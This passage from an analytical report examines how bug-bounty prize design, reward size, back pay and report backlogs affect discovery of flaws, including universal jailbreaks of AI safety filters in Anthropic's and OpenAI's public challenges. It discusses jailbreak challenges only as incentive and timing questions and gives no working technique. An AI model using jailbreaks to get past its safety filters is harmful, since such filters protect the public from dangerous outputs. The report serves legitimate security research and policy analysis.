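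If some people would search for free, the limit disappears and an unlimited crowd almost certainly finds the flaw. There may be many such people, since Anthropic's challenge opened without a prize. But the model assumes that one person's failure doesn't make the next person's more likely, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. If a filter blocks every method that testers know, a thousand more testers with the same knowledge won't help much.

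### Larger crowds and smaller prizes

Inviting more people can make discovery less likely. In one of the paper's examples, searching costs most people nearly as much as the prize, and the chance of discovery falls from 31.1% with two invited people to 29.2% with four. With more rivals, the highest cost at which a person will search drops only slightly, but so many people have costs near that threshold that each person's chance of taking part falls from 17% to 8%. With six people, the chance of discovery rises to 29.9%, and for most plausible cost distributions it keeps rising once the crowd is large enough. Hiring an expert who will search regardless can also lower the chance of discovery if she isn't very skilled, because her presence discourages the volunteers.

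These declines are small, and Gersbach and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on costs, they don't happen at all when the flaw is hard enough to find. Universal jailbreaks of well-defended models seem hard to find. If each of the 183 people who attacked Anthropic's prototype had independently had a 2% chance of success, there would have been only about a 1 in 40 chance that all of them failed. They did all fail, so each person's chance was probably lower than 2%, and a company in Anthropic's position probably has little reason to worry about inviting too many people.

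Data from ordinary software also favor large crowds. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne and found that the number of bugs discovered grew more than proportionally with the number of researchers. But those programs pay for many different bugs, so a newcomer isn't always competing for the same reward. Products with more bugs may also attract more researchers, which would explain part of the correlation.

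Gersbach and colleagues also compare one large prize with several smaller ones. When the total prize money is fixed, a single prize attracts the most searchers and gives the best chance of discovery. A second prize is paid only if at least two people find the flaw, so moving money into it makes searching less attractive. Equal prizes for every rank attract the fewest searchers.

The sponsor may still prefer to split the money. In the two-person example, suppose finding the flaw is worth $20,000 to the company. With a single $10,000 prize, the company finds the flaw 89% of the time and gains about $8,900 on average after paying the winner. With a first prize of $7,500 and a second of $2,500, the threshold falls to $6,000 and the chance of discovery to 84%. But the average payout also falls, from about $8,900 to $7,200, partly because the company often doesn't have to pay the second prize,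 so its average gain rises to $9,600.

The company could get the same result by offering a single, smaller prize of about $8,570. In the model, splitting a fixed budget helps only by attracting fewer searchers, so a sponsor that can choose any prize never needs to split it. If finding the flaw were worth $40,000 to the company, the single $10,000 prize would be better. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore choose a smaller prize than would be best for everyone else. Since most of the harm from a dangerous jailbreak would fall on outsiders, the public would probably want the company to prioritize finding it over saving prize money.

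### Effects on when people report

The Crowdsearch model doesn't include time. The sponsor draws the winner at random from everyone who found the flaw, so the model can't be used to show that first-finder prizes make anyone report sooner. The argument that they do rests on simple reasoning about incentives. Someone who already has a complete universal jailbreak gains no money by waiting and risks losing the $25,000 to another finder, so she will probably report it the same day.

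The timing in Anthropic's challenge fits this reasoning but is weak evidence for it. The first full pass came within about four days of the prize announcement, whereas nobody succeeded in two months against the prototype. But the challenge was easier because it had fewer questions, a different set of filters, and an automated grader that gave participants quick feedback on whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic says real attackers would not have this feedback.

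First-finder prizes are likely to delay reports of partial findings. Suppose a tester in the GPT-5.5 round found a prompt on 4 May that got the model to answer three of the five questions, and then took until 25 May to get all five answered. If she reported on 4 May, she might get a small award of unknown size, but OpenAI might also block her method, which would ruin her chance at the $25,000. She would probably wait, and OpenAI would lose three weeks in which it could have worked on a filter. The programmer Simon Willison made a related complaint about Anthropic's first test. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps.

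Past payouts may give testers little reason to count on discretionary awards. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that OpenAI's broader safety bounty had rewarded six reports, with a recent average of $250, the program's minimum. That program is separate from the biology bounties. According to the post, the most likely explanation for these figures was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why, so a tester with a partial jailbreak can't easily guess what it is worth.

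A company that hosts the test can recover some of the lost time by reading the attempts itself. Anthropic could see how many participants had passed each level, from 339 at the first to four at the last, without waiting for anyone to write a report. But a partial jailbreak is easier to understand when the person who found it explains it than when the company has to pick it out of 300,000 chats.

Late entrants have less reason to start. OpenAI took applications for the GPT-5.5 round until 22 June, eight weeks into testing. If an applicant thought there was a 40% chance that someone had already won, the $25,000 prize was worth at most $15,000 to her, before she considered her remaining rivals. OpenAI has not promised in its announcements to tell participants when somebody wins, and the winner has agreed to keep quiet. Some testers may therefore keep working toward a prize that has already been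 won, and others who could have found a second jailbreak may never start.

Researchers seem to lose interest in older bounty programs for ordinary software. Maillart and colleagues found that most discoveries came within weeks of a program's launch. The discovery rate then fell on a trend that would put the tenth week at about 40% of the first, and researchers moved on to newer programs. Twitter's program was an exception, with a nearly constant rate. Maillart and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that the difficulty of finding each further bug rose faster than the rewards, so the decline doesn't show that the first-finder rule drove people away. A new bounty round for each AI model might bring back some of the early rush, but nobody has shown this.

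The rule also leaves duplicate reports unpaid. When two reports describe the same flaw, this mostly saves the company money, although the second report is a useful sign that attackers may find the flaw too. The rule makes less sense for jailbreaks that reach the same goal in different ways, because the company may need a separate fix for each. A tester who learns that she came second has little reason to spend another day writing up her method. Anthropic decided to pay its extra $25,000 only after the challenge, so the money could not have motivated the people who received it. But it might persuade people who miss the main prize next time to submit their results anyway.

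Finally, small judging errors matter more in a race. Anthropic's automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question. If two people had finished an hour apart, a single refusal could have decided who won $10,000. Anthropic estimated, however, that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions, and most users ran the grader again after a refusal. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

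### Other ways to pay

A company could get partial findings sooner by publishing a reward for each stage. OpenAI might pay $2,000 for each of the five questions and another $15,000 for a jailbreak that answers all of them. The tester with three answers on 4 May could then claim $6,000 immediately. She would still hesitate if reporting them led OpenAI to block her method before she finished, so the company would have to let her continue on an unchanged copy of the system. Anthropic could have used this arrangement in its February challenge, because it did not alter its filters while the challenge ran. However, some people would take the $6,000 and stop, and the $15,000 prize would attract fewer people who were confident of answering all five questions.

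Testers who aren't competing for a prize have less reason to hold back partial results. A government institute, for example, can pay its staff whether or not they find anything. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute gave it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during joint testing. Some led to changes in the product or in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and others to more training for its filters. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to the institute's results. However, this kind of cooperation reaches far fewer people than a public bounty does.

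Another option is to pay for every new universal jailbreak. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes Anthropic's bounties this way, including a round in May 2025 that lasted about a week and paid up to $25,000 for each one. People who enter late or find a jailbreak after someone else has can still earn a reward if their method is new. The company has to decide what counts as new, which Google has described as difficult, and it can't know in advance how much it will spend. A finder might also present small variations on one method as separate discoveries.

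Companies could also split one prize equally among everyone who reports within a set period, such as two weeks, of the first report. In the Crowdsearch model, this would attract the same number of searchers as a random draw. With three finders, a one-in-three chance of $25,000 has the same average value as a certain $8,333. Real people who dislike risk might prefer the equal split. But finders would have less reason to hurry, because they could wait almost two weeks after the first report and still receive a full share. A finder could also pass her method to three friends so that the group collects four shares.

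Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by the researcher Ozment for ordinary software, in which the reward starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a bug. The increase is meant to offset the growing difficulty of finding each new bug. Only the first reporter gets paid, so a finder must weigh a larger reward against the risk that somebody else reports first. If the reward has reached $10,000 and rises by $500 a day, a finder who waits one more day gains $500 if nobody else reports and loses $10,000 if somebody does. On average, waiting pays if the daily chance of somebody else reporting is below about 5%. A finder who believes she has few rivals may therefore withhold a serious bug for days or weeks while users remain exposed.

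Occasional increases in a fixed reward can have the same effect if finders see them coming. Someone who completed a GPT-5.5 jailbreak in June 2026 would have had a reason to wait for July's increase if she had known about it. OpenAI seems to have addressed this problem in its separate program for security vulnerabilities. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026), a German news item written with AI assistance, reports that OpenAI raised those rewards in November 2026 and paid the difference to people who had reported in the previous 30 days. If finders expect such back pay, they lose little by reporting just before an increase. Schock also says OpenAI plans temporary campaigns with higher rewards for new features, which could encourage people to save a finding for the next campaign.

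In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) suggest that a company hide an artificial bug in its software and offer a prize for finding it, alongside the prizes for real bugs. People who come for the planted bug also look for real ones. In the model, one planted bug is enough, because the money attracts the most people when it goes to the bug that is easiest to find. Planting one helps when the company values finding real bugs highly, when real bugs are likely to exist, or when the prize budget is small.

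In the bottom row of the earlier table, the lowest search cost is $2,000 and a single $25,000 prize gives a 37% chance of discovery. If the company instead offers $12,500 for the real flaw and $12,500 for a planted one that every searcher is sure to find, the paper's formulas give an increase in the expected number of searchers from about 5 to 10, and the chance that someone finds the real flaw rises to 64%. The company's average payout also rises, from about $9,300 to $20,500, because somebody almost always collects the prize for the planted bug. A single prize of about $32,000 for the real flaw would give the same chance of discovery at the same average cost. Planting a bug therefore mainly helps a company that can't promise more money, which probably doesn't describe the largest AI developers.

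This too is a mathematical result, not evidence from a real bounty, and it would need some adapting for AI systems. A company shouldn't weaken a public model's safeguards to attract testers, but it could add an easy, harmless target to a private test copy, such as a code word the AI is told to keep secret. In the mathematical model, anyone who searches looks for every bug at once, but real testers might find the code word in an hour, collect the money, and leave without trying the hard questions.

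## Bounty size and the race between researchers and attackers

Researchers who look for a flaw compete with attackers as well as with each other. Suppose researchers, as a group, find a particular flaw at a rate of once a year, and attackers find it at the same rate. Each side has a 50% chance of finding it first, and the first discovery takes six months on average, compared with a year if only one side were searching. If a larger bounty doubles the researchers' rate, their chance of being first rises to 67% and the average wait falls to four months. If the researchers' rate is *r* per year and the attackers' rate is *a*, the researchers' chance of being first is r ÷ (r + a), and the average wait for the first discovery is 1 ÷ (r + a) years.

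Further doublings help less. At four a year, researchers are first 80% of the time, and at eight a year, 89%. Attackers search just as hard as before and lose more often only because researchers find the flaw first. Whether a real bounty works this way depends on how strongly researchers respond to money and whether attackers are looking for the same flaws.

### A model of what the company should pay

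*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a race like this mathematically for an ordinary software company. The company first chooses when to release its product and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Three groups then search for flaws. Expert researchers can find both kinds and earn a bounty plus some reputation for a severe one. Non-experts can find only minor flaws. Attackers look only for severe flaws, which they can profit from through ransomware, stolen data or a sale. Searching harder costs everyone more, and only the first to find a flaw gains anything.

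The company loses a large sum if attackers find a severe flaw first, and a much smaller one if an ordinary user runs into a minor flaw. Experts ignore minor flaws as long as severe ones pay well enough for the effort, which Gal-Or and colleagues think is the more common case in practice. If a severe flaw exists, the chance that attackers find it first is

m ÷ (n + m) × [1 + nK ÷ ((n + m)(n + m − 1)) × (W ÷ c₁ − (R + B) ÷ c₂)]

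There are *n* experts and *m* attackers, and *K* is the probability that a severe flaw remains at release. *W* is the attackers' expected gain, *B* is the bounty and *R* is the value of the reputation. *c₁* is twice an attacker's cost of searching at full intensity, and *c₂* is twice an expert's. A higher bounty makes the last bracket smaller, so attackers win less often. The whole effect comes from experts searching harder, because attackers' effort doesn't depend on the bounty.

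The most profitable bounty for a severe flaw, where *L* is the company's loss from a breach, is

B = ½ × [L + (c₂ ÷ c₁)W − R] − c₂(n + m)(n + m − 1) ÷ (2mK)

In an invented example, two experts and two attackers search for a severe flaw that has a 50% chance of remaining. Attackers would gain $80,000 from it, and experts would gain reputation worth $20,000. A breach would cost the company $300,000. Searching at full intensity costs each searcher $10,000, so *c₁* and *c₂* are both $20,000. Without a bounty, attackers find the flaw first 62.5% of the time. The formula gives a best bounty of $60,000, which lowers that figure to 50%.

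The company's expected cost falls only from $93,750 to $90,000, because it now pays $60,000 even for flaws that experts would have found for the reputation alone. If a breach also did $100,000 of harm to users and the company had to cover it, the company would offer $110,000 and attackers would win about 40% of the time. A company that doesn't have to cover this harm has no reason to offer the extra $50,000.

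If new software cut the attackers' cost of searching at full intensity from $10,000 to $6,250 without helping the experts, the best bounty would rise to $84,000, and attackers would still win more often than before (55% of the time). If tools help both sides equally, Gal-Or and colleagues expect the race to speed up without changing its basic logic.

A simpler rule applies to minor flaws: the bounty should be half the company's expected loss from users finding the flaw themselves. If there is a 40% chance that a user would run into a flaw, and that would cost the company $5,000, the expected loss is $2,000 and the bounty should be $1,000.

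The company in the model also chooses when to release its product. Waiting loses sales but gives it time to remove more flaws. A bounty program is worth most when many flaws remain, so having one makes the last weeks of testing less valuable, and in the basic version of the model the company ships earlier. Gal-Or and colleagues describe this as a result within the model, and it can weaken or disappear once they add slow fixes and the cost of checking reports. If companies do ship earlier in practice, their products have more flaws at release, which offsets some of the benefit of having researchers look for them.

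More surprisingly, the model implies that a company running a private program should invite fewer experts than there are attackers, about five for every ten. As in the Crowdsearch model, extra rivals discourage the others. But the result depends on the assumption that somebody always finds the flaw, so an extra searcher can change who finds it but can't make discovery more likely. Because of this assumption, the model, unlike the simple race, doesn't predict how much sooner the first discovery comes when more people search. In the HackerOne data from Maillart and colleagues, larger crowds found disproportionately more bugs, which suggests that inviting more people has benefits the model leaves out.

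The winner-take-all assumption also fits some AI flaws poorly. Gal-Or and colleagues justify it for attackers by arguing that an attack usually alerts the company, which then blocks everyone else. That seems plausible for ransomware, but a person who quietly uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon may alert nobody, so others could keep using it.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

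The best evidence on how researchers respond to money comes from Google's program for security vulnerabilities in its ordinary products. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than a decade without a substantial change, but kept rewards for the least important products the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), whose authors are all affiliated with Google's research division, covers reports made between January 2023 and December 2024. It counts 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers, excluding those found through grants and special events.

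The comparison group was two other Google programs, for abuse and for open-source software, whose posted rewards did not change. These received 367 bugs from 199 researchers. Few people moved between programs, so the comparison programs did not lose many researchers to the better-paying one.

After the program raised its rewards in July 2024, it received about 37% more bugs a month. This rise is statistically significant in a simple comparison of the averages before and after. But bug counts were changing anyway, so Wang and colleagues also fitted separate trend lines before and after the raise and measured the jump between them. They estimated a jump of ten bugs a month, with a 95% interval from eight fewer to 28 more, and concluded that there is no definitive evidence that higher rewards caused the increase in the total.

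The total also depends on bugs in Google's cloud products, which made up about 40% of the program's earlier bugs. These products got their own program, with similar rewards, in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues excluded the cloud bugs, they no longer saw an increase in the total. Publicity for the new cloud program may partly explain this, as may a large grant in December 2024 that drew top researchers away from their usual work on the non-cloud products.

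Results are stronger for the most valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues measured value by whether the bug was in the parts of Google with the widest impact ("Tier 0"), how bad the attack was (severity), and whether a reviewer labeled the report exceptionally good ("high merit"). The elasticity in the table is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. At an elasticity of 0.2, for example, doubling the average payment brings 20% more bugs.

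| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, where rewards rose | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| All, comparison programs | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.14 | −0.70 to 1.80 |

Tier 0 bugs rose from roughly one every three months to more than three a month, and the jump in July 2024 is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues call this the closest they have to causal evidence. The rise in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs also remains when they exclude cloud products. But the 7.24 figure is uncertain because it compares about 20 bugs with a handful. Google also regrouped its products in the new reward table, so some of the jump might come from labeling.

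The average payment for a high or critical bug more than tripled, from about $2,300 to $7,600, but the number of such bugs rose by only about half. That is an elasticity of 0.24, hardly different from the figure for all bugs. Higher pay seems to have moved researchers toward the products Google cares about most and led them to write better reports, but it seems to have had a much weaker effect on how many serious bugs they found.

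Some of that attention came from elsewhere in the program. Bugs in Google's normal products, the middle tier, fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, or from roughly ten a month to seven. This is probably a good trade for Google, but researchers may now take longer to find flaws in those products.

Average payments are also an imperfect measure of the incentive. In the comparison programs, the average rose by 76% even though Google had not changed the posted rewards, presumably because people submitted different bugs. If better bugs raise the average payment without any change in rewards, an elasticity based on that average confuses the size of the incentive with its result.

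### Veterans and newcomers

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had reported to the program before the increase, from people who first reported afterwards. Veterans accounted for much of the growth in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs. They may have been able to find such bugs all along but thought the work paid well enough only after the increase.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a few were unusually productive in their first six months. None of the most productive newcomers had come from another Google program. They may have been more skilled, been willing to work harder for more money, or come from other companies' programs, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

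Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of researchers. Professionals depend on bounties for much of their income and choose programs that pay well. Others find a bug while using a product, or look for bugs as a hobby, and mainly need a reward that makes writing a report worth the effort. That would explain why tripling the rewards didn't attract many more researchers. If this is right, AI companies should expect something similar. A student who happens to notice that a chatbot leaks data will probably report it whether the bounty is $500 or $5,000, while a specialist choosing between Google and OpenAI will compare their bounties.

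If the productive newcomers came to Google from other companies, those companies lost researchers, and software users as a whole would gain less than one would estimate from Google's numbers alone. Wang and colleagues did not know of any major pay increase at competing programs during those months, so Google's pay rose relative to theirs. If every company raised its pay equally, the effect on each might be smaller.

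An older study also found that larger bounties brought only slightly more reports in total. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used HackerOne's private records for many companies' ordinary software, with more than 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020. It estimated a median elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 and concluded that money was not the main motive for most researchers. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe they can run a program cheaply.

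Comparing bounties and report counts directly can be misleading, because a company might raise its rewards when reports decline, which would make generous programs look ineffective. Sridhar and Ng tried to avoid this problem by using outside events, such as news of major breaches, that could push companies into running programs. Their method still could not account for how severe the reports were or how many systems each company opened to testing. The elasticity of 0.21 for all of Google's bugs fits their estimate well. They could not have detected the strong response for the most valuable bugs, so the two studies don't conflict on that point.

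Sridhar and Ng also found no evidence that new programs on HackerOne reduced the number of reports to existing ones, whereas Maillart and colleagues had found a reduction. Sridhar and Ng's more recent analysis uses better data and makes some attempt to isolate the cause, but neither paper shows what happens when one of the largest companies triples its top reward.

### OpenAI's increase in November 2026

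On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its bounty for security vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security, the middle of the reward range for a medium, high or critical flaw is now, on average, over four times what it was. A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's developer platform can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. Exceptional findings can still earn $100,000, so apart from the bonuses, the large increases were below the maximum. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported that OpenAI had raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025.

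Those bonuses multiply. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the factors as 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further bonus for loyalty to the program. The highest total, $171,925, implies that the top loyalty bonus is also 15%. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click. The reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, a base of $30,000 multiplied by all three bonuses.

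OpenAI says it pays more for good reports because they speed up fixes. A reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows engineers when somebody can exploit it, so they can start on the fix sooner. The bonus also gives finders a reason to spend longer on their reports. If a finder spends an extra day making her demonstration reliable and saves the engineers three, users get the fix sooner, but spending two weeks polishing the report to earn 15% more would probably delay it.

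If OpenAI's researchers responded as Google's did, a 300% increase in payments would produce about 60% more reports, with a range of 26% to 135% based on the interval for all bugs. In the simple race, a 60% faster search would raise the researchers' chance of being first from 50% to 62%. These estimates are rough at best, because OpenAI changed its posted ranges while the elasticity is based on actual payments, and because Google's study ended before AI tools for finding bugs became common.

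### Why back pay removes a reason to wait

A researcher who expected the November increase, and had found a flaw worth $6,500 under the old rules and $30,000 under the new ones, would have gained by waiting unless she thought someone else was more than 78% likely to report it first. Even a rumor of an increase might lead her to delay reporting the flaw for a few weeks, during which attackers could find it too.

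OpenAI removed most of this incentive by applying the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for. It also promised to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. A finder who reported on 20 October would therefore get the higher base reward without waiting until November, and by waiting she would risk losing it to somebody who reported first.

Researchers get the difference if they received their award in the 30 days before the announcement, regardless of when they submitted their report. Someone who reported in August and was paid on 10 October would get it, whereas someone who reported in early September and was paid on 20 September would not. This gives a slight and rather odd advantage to people whose reports OpenAI handled slowly.

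Nobody holding back a report in October had been promised back pay, so the policy can't have brought those reports in sooner. It is useful for the next increase, because finders now have some reason to expect OpenAI to give back pay again. A standing promise in the program's rules would be even better.

GitHub (2026), by contrast, announced that its new bounty structure would apply only to reports made on or after 27 July 2026, and that it would judge earlier reports under the old structure. This protects people who reported in good faith under the old terms. But a known starting date also gives people a reason to delay reporting flaws that will earn them more under the new terms, and to hurry to report those that will earn them less.

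Finders still have a reason to save a flaw for one of OpenAI's temporary campaigns, because the company's back pay apparently leaves out the campaigns' 30% bonus. A finder can expect to earn more by waiting if they put the chance that someone else will report the flaw first below 23%, and many probably do.

### Whether both sides look for the same flaws

In the simple race, researchers and attackers look for the same flaw. If attackers mostly look for other flaws, even an early report from a researcher does less to preempt their attacks.

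Rediscovery rates give some idea of the overlap. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for ordinary software in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Other people had found and disclosed under 1% of the flaws behind these exploits within 90 days, about 6% within a year and about 40% over the 14 years of data. If attackers found each flaw at a rate of once a year, as in the simple race, they would rediscover 22% within 90 days and 63% within a year.

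A low rediscovery rate means that attackers are unlikely to find a flaw in the weeks after a researcher reports it, but also that researchers are unlikely to find the flaws attackers already hold, so those can stay useful for years. The true overlap is probably higher than RAND's figures, because Ablon and Bogart could count only public disclosures, which leave out flaws that attackers find and use quietly. Jailbreaks may also be easier to rediscover than software bugs, since millions of people try different wordings on the same few models every day.

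The two sides also seem to prefer different kinds of bugs. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi and colleagues (2023) compared the bugs that outside bounty hunters reported in the Chromium and Firefox browsers with those that the browsers' own teams found and those that attackers exploited. They found significant differences between the three groups of bugs, and recommended that companies give hunters more reason to look for the kinds that attackers exploit.

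A company could receive twice as many reports and hardly affect attackers if the extra reports concern bugs that attackers don't want. Google pays more for bugs in its most sensitive products, which makes sense if attackers care about the same products. An AI company could study how criminals misuse its model and pay most for flaws that would help them. To do this, it has to notice the misuse, which is much harder with a quiet jailbreak than with stolen data.

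Money may also matter because some people could become either researchers or attackers. Gal-Or and colleagues treat everyone as permanently ethical or permanently malicious, but *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models hackers who might misuse a flaw for economic gain. If so, a larger bounty could also persuade someone who has already found a flaw to report it rather than sell it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, quote a researcher from earlier interviews who now prefers to disclose flaws but says that 10 or 15 years ago, when he needed the money, he would have taken any offer. A $30,000 bounty is more likely to persuade someone like him than a $6,500 one, though the best offers on the illegal market are probably far higher than either.

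Park and Park's own model, from October 2026, describes how people choose which systems to search. Attackers tend to gain more from a flaw than researchers do. "Open" systems cost little to examine because the company documents them, promises not to sue, or pays for reports. "Closed" systems cost more. If searching a closed system takes $5,000 worth of work, and a flaw in it is worth $3,000 to a researcher and $50,000 to an attacker, only the attacker will search it. Park and Park prove that with enough searchers, a researcher is always more likely, and an attacker less likely, to find the flaw first in an open system than in a closed one.

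This suggests that a company can improve its odds without raising its rewards, by making testing easier for honest researchers. Free test accounts and a safe harbor do this, and unlike published details of how a system works, they do little for attackers, who weren't worried about breaking the terms of service anyway. But the result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that at least a few honest researchers can examine an open system at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost, the proof no longer applies directly, although Park and Park think open systems would still be safer in practice.

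HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, an undated post about research with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone does not control the market for flaws. According to the post, bounties still help, especially for younger software, but rewarding tools and techniques that help people find flaws is a more efficient way to deplete attackers' stockpiles. This makes sense if rediscovery is rare, because a tool that finds 500 bugs is more likely than a bounty that buys ten to turn up one that attackers hold. OpenAI seems to want both bounties and tools. On the day it raised its bounties, it announced that researchers from a security firm called Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

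### More reports and faster fixes

None of these bounty studies measured how long fixes took. Wang and colleagues dated each bug by the day somebody reported it, and Sridhar and Ng counted valid reports. A 37% rise in bugs reported to Google would therefore look the same in the results whether Google fixed each one faster, slower or at the same speed.

The delay between the report and the fix matters because attackers can still find the flaw during that time. The table again uses the simple race, where attackers find the flaw at a rate of once a year, and counts every case in which they find it before the fix.

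| Researchers' rate | Time from report to full fix | Chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 90 days | 61% |
| Two a year | 90 days | 48% |
| Two a year | 180 days | 59% |
| One a year | 7 days | 51% |
| Two a year | 7 days | 35% |

Doubling the researchers' rate adds 13 percentage points if fixes still take 90 days. If the extra reports overwhelm the engineers and fixes take twice as long, nearly all of that gain disappears. Fixing flaws within a week, with the researchers' rate unchanged, gives almost the same gain as doubling it. These numbers assume that attackers find flaws far more often than RAND's figures suggest, so the delay before the fix matters less for a flaw that only a specialist could find and more for one that is easy to find.

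Slow fixes can also weaken the bounty. Sridhar and Ng point out that until the company fixes a flaw, other researchers may keep finding it and earn nothing. Someone who has spent a week on a flaw that another person reported four months earlier may well switch to the bounty program of a company that fixes flaws faster, even if it pays less.

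## Report backlogs and limits on who may submit

Before engineers can start on a fix, someone has to read the report and decide whether the flaw is real. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week and receives 120. After ten weeks, 200 reports are waiting, and if the team takes them in order, a serious new one waits two weeks before anyone opens it. Hiring enough people to check 120 a week would stop the backlog from growing, but new reports would still wait almost 12 days. If the team could check 140 a week, it would clear the backlog in another ten weeks.

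A team can't easily tell which reports are the most serious and should be read first, because finders describe their own reports, and an AI tool can label an imaginary bug "critical" as easily as a real one. IT Brew quoted Turso, a software company that closed its bounty, as saying that a worthless report takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer.

### The rise in reports during 2026

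HackerOne dates the rise in reports to February 2026, when more capable AI models came out. Tony Lee, its vice president of operations, wrote in *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) that the platform's report volume from July to September was the highest on record, 130% above a year earlier. Bugcrowd said in March that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It blamed novices who did not check their AI tools' output, automated pipelines that sent near-identical reports in bulk, and security firms that were apparently using Bugcrowd's verdicts to train AI systems. The firms used several accounts to send thin reports and learn which ones the reviewers accepted.

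Duplic reports have risen even faster. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. People who run similar tools on the same code tend to find the same bugs. Someone at Google still has to read each report to tell whether it is a duplicate.

Many of the extra reports are real. HackerOne said submissions in March 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier, while the share it confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. The number of real vulnerabilities reported must therefore have risen by about as much, so engineers would have had more to fix even if every invalid report had been filtered out.

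Public programs for open-source code did worse, because anyone can run a tool on the code. The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data, which had run a bounty with HackerOne since 2019. Sims writes in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that the share of curl's reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the program would end on 31 January 2026, in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

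Six months earlier, Stenberg had warned in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that ending bounty payments would make curl less attractive to some highly skilled researchers and might not stop the flood of reports. He did not oppose AI tools as such, and a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

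After the bounty ended, Stenberg saw far fewer worthless AI-written reports and more credible ones, according to ThreatCluster's *Increased AI-Generated Security Reports Overwhelm Open Source Maintainers*, a summary of an article in The Register. This fits the idea that the bounty mainly attracted people who didn't check their findings, but AI tools were improving during the same months, which could explain much of the change. The credible reports also took a lot of work to handle.

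CSO Online (2026) reported that in March 2026 Google began to require stronger proof for some tiers of its open-source program, such as a fix that the project had already accepted. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, citing automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement reproduced in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The pause does not affect earlier reports or reports about the program's software supply chain, and some product flaws may still qualify for Google's cloud program.

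These figures mostly describe ordinary software, and the platforms' totals don't separate out flaws in AI products. But HackerOne hosts Anthropic's bounty and Bugcrowd hosts both of OpenAI's, so the same platforms handle reports about AI systems. HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* records a 210% rise in valid reports about AI in a year. Google's program for AI products is separate from the paused one, and Google (2026) has also added rewards for flaws in Chrome's AI features. At least one AI company, Winston AI, has had to close its bounty temporarily, and Splunk lists it among the companies whose public bounties suffered from automated or low-value submissions.

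### Six ways to shorten the queue

| Limit | Example | Main cost to an honest finder |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration of the flaw | GitHub, since May 2026 | Extra work on each report |
| Cap on submissions | Immunefi: one report a day until the first paid one | Real flaws wait outside the queue |
| Deposit or fee | Cantina, Firedancer | Money at risk |
| Identity check | HackerOne and Bugcrowd bounties | Loss of anonymity |
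| Reputation threshold | Node.js program on HackerOne | Newcomers can't report |
| Automated triage | HackerOne, HackenProof, Elastic | A machine may close a valid report |

A fee deters speculative reports by making them unprofitable. If 1% of the reports from an automated pipeline earn $1,000, each is worth $10 on average, so a $20 fee would make the pipeline lose money. A specialist with a 40% chance of the same reward expects $400 and would hardly notice the fee. Cantina, a platform for cryptocurrency software, refunds its deposit if it rejects a report made in good faith. Firedancer, a program used to run the Solana cryptocurrency network, is stricter. According to Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, researchers must destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if the report is a duplicate. Someone who reports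 a safety flaw without expecting a reward would have little reason to pay a fee, so a company that charges one also needs to keep a free channel.

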